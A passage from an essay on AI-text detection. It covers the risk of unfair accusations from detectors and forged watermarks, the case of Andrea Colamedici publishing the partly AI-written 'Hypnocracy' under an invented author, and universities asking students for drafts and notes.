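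A correct detection can also lead to an unfair accusation. Germani and Spitale give the example of a research group that checks all its own facts and lets a model tidy the prose. A detector may flag a lightly edited AI draft but miss a thoroughly rewritten one, so the group could come under suspicion while someone who had a whole article invented and then disguised goes undetected. They also warn that people could forge a watermark to discredit genuine writing, leaving its author in much the same position as the photographer with the forged mark.

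Their own paper is an example of open use, since they say they drafted and revised it with AI. The Italian author Andrea Colamedici instead hid his use of AI. He published *Hypnocracy*, partly written with ChatGPT and Claude, under the name of an invented philosopher, Jianwei Xun, and later revealed that this was a philosophical experiment. Most experts and critics had not noticed AI's part in it. Colamedici deceived readers about who wrote the book, at least for a while, and the false name would have misled them even if a detector had flagged every page as AI-written.

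A university that suspects an essay can ask for the original material, as journals do when a figure looks wrong. Notes, earlier drafts and a conversation about the argument would help an honest student far more than a second detector. They would also help a student who ran her own sentences through a rewriting service because she feared a false accusation, though she would still have to explain the rewriting.
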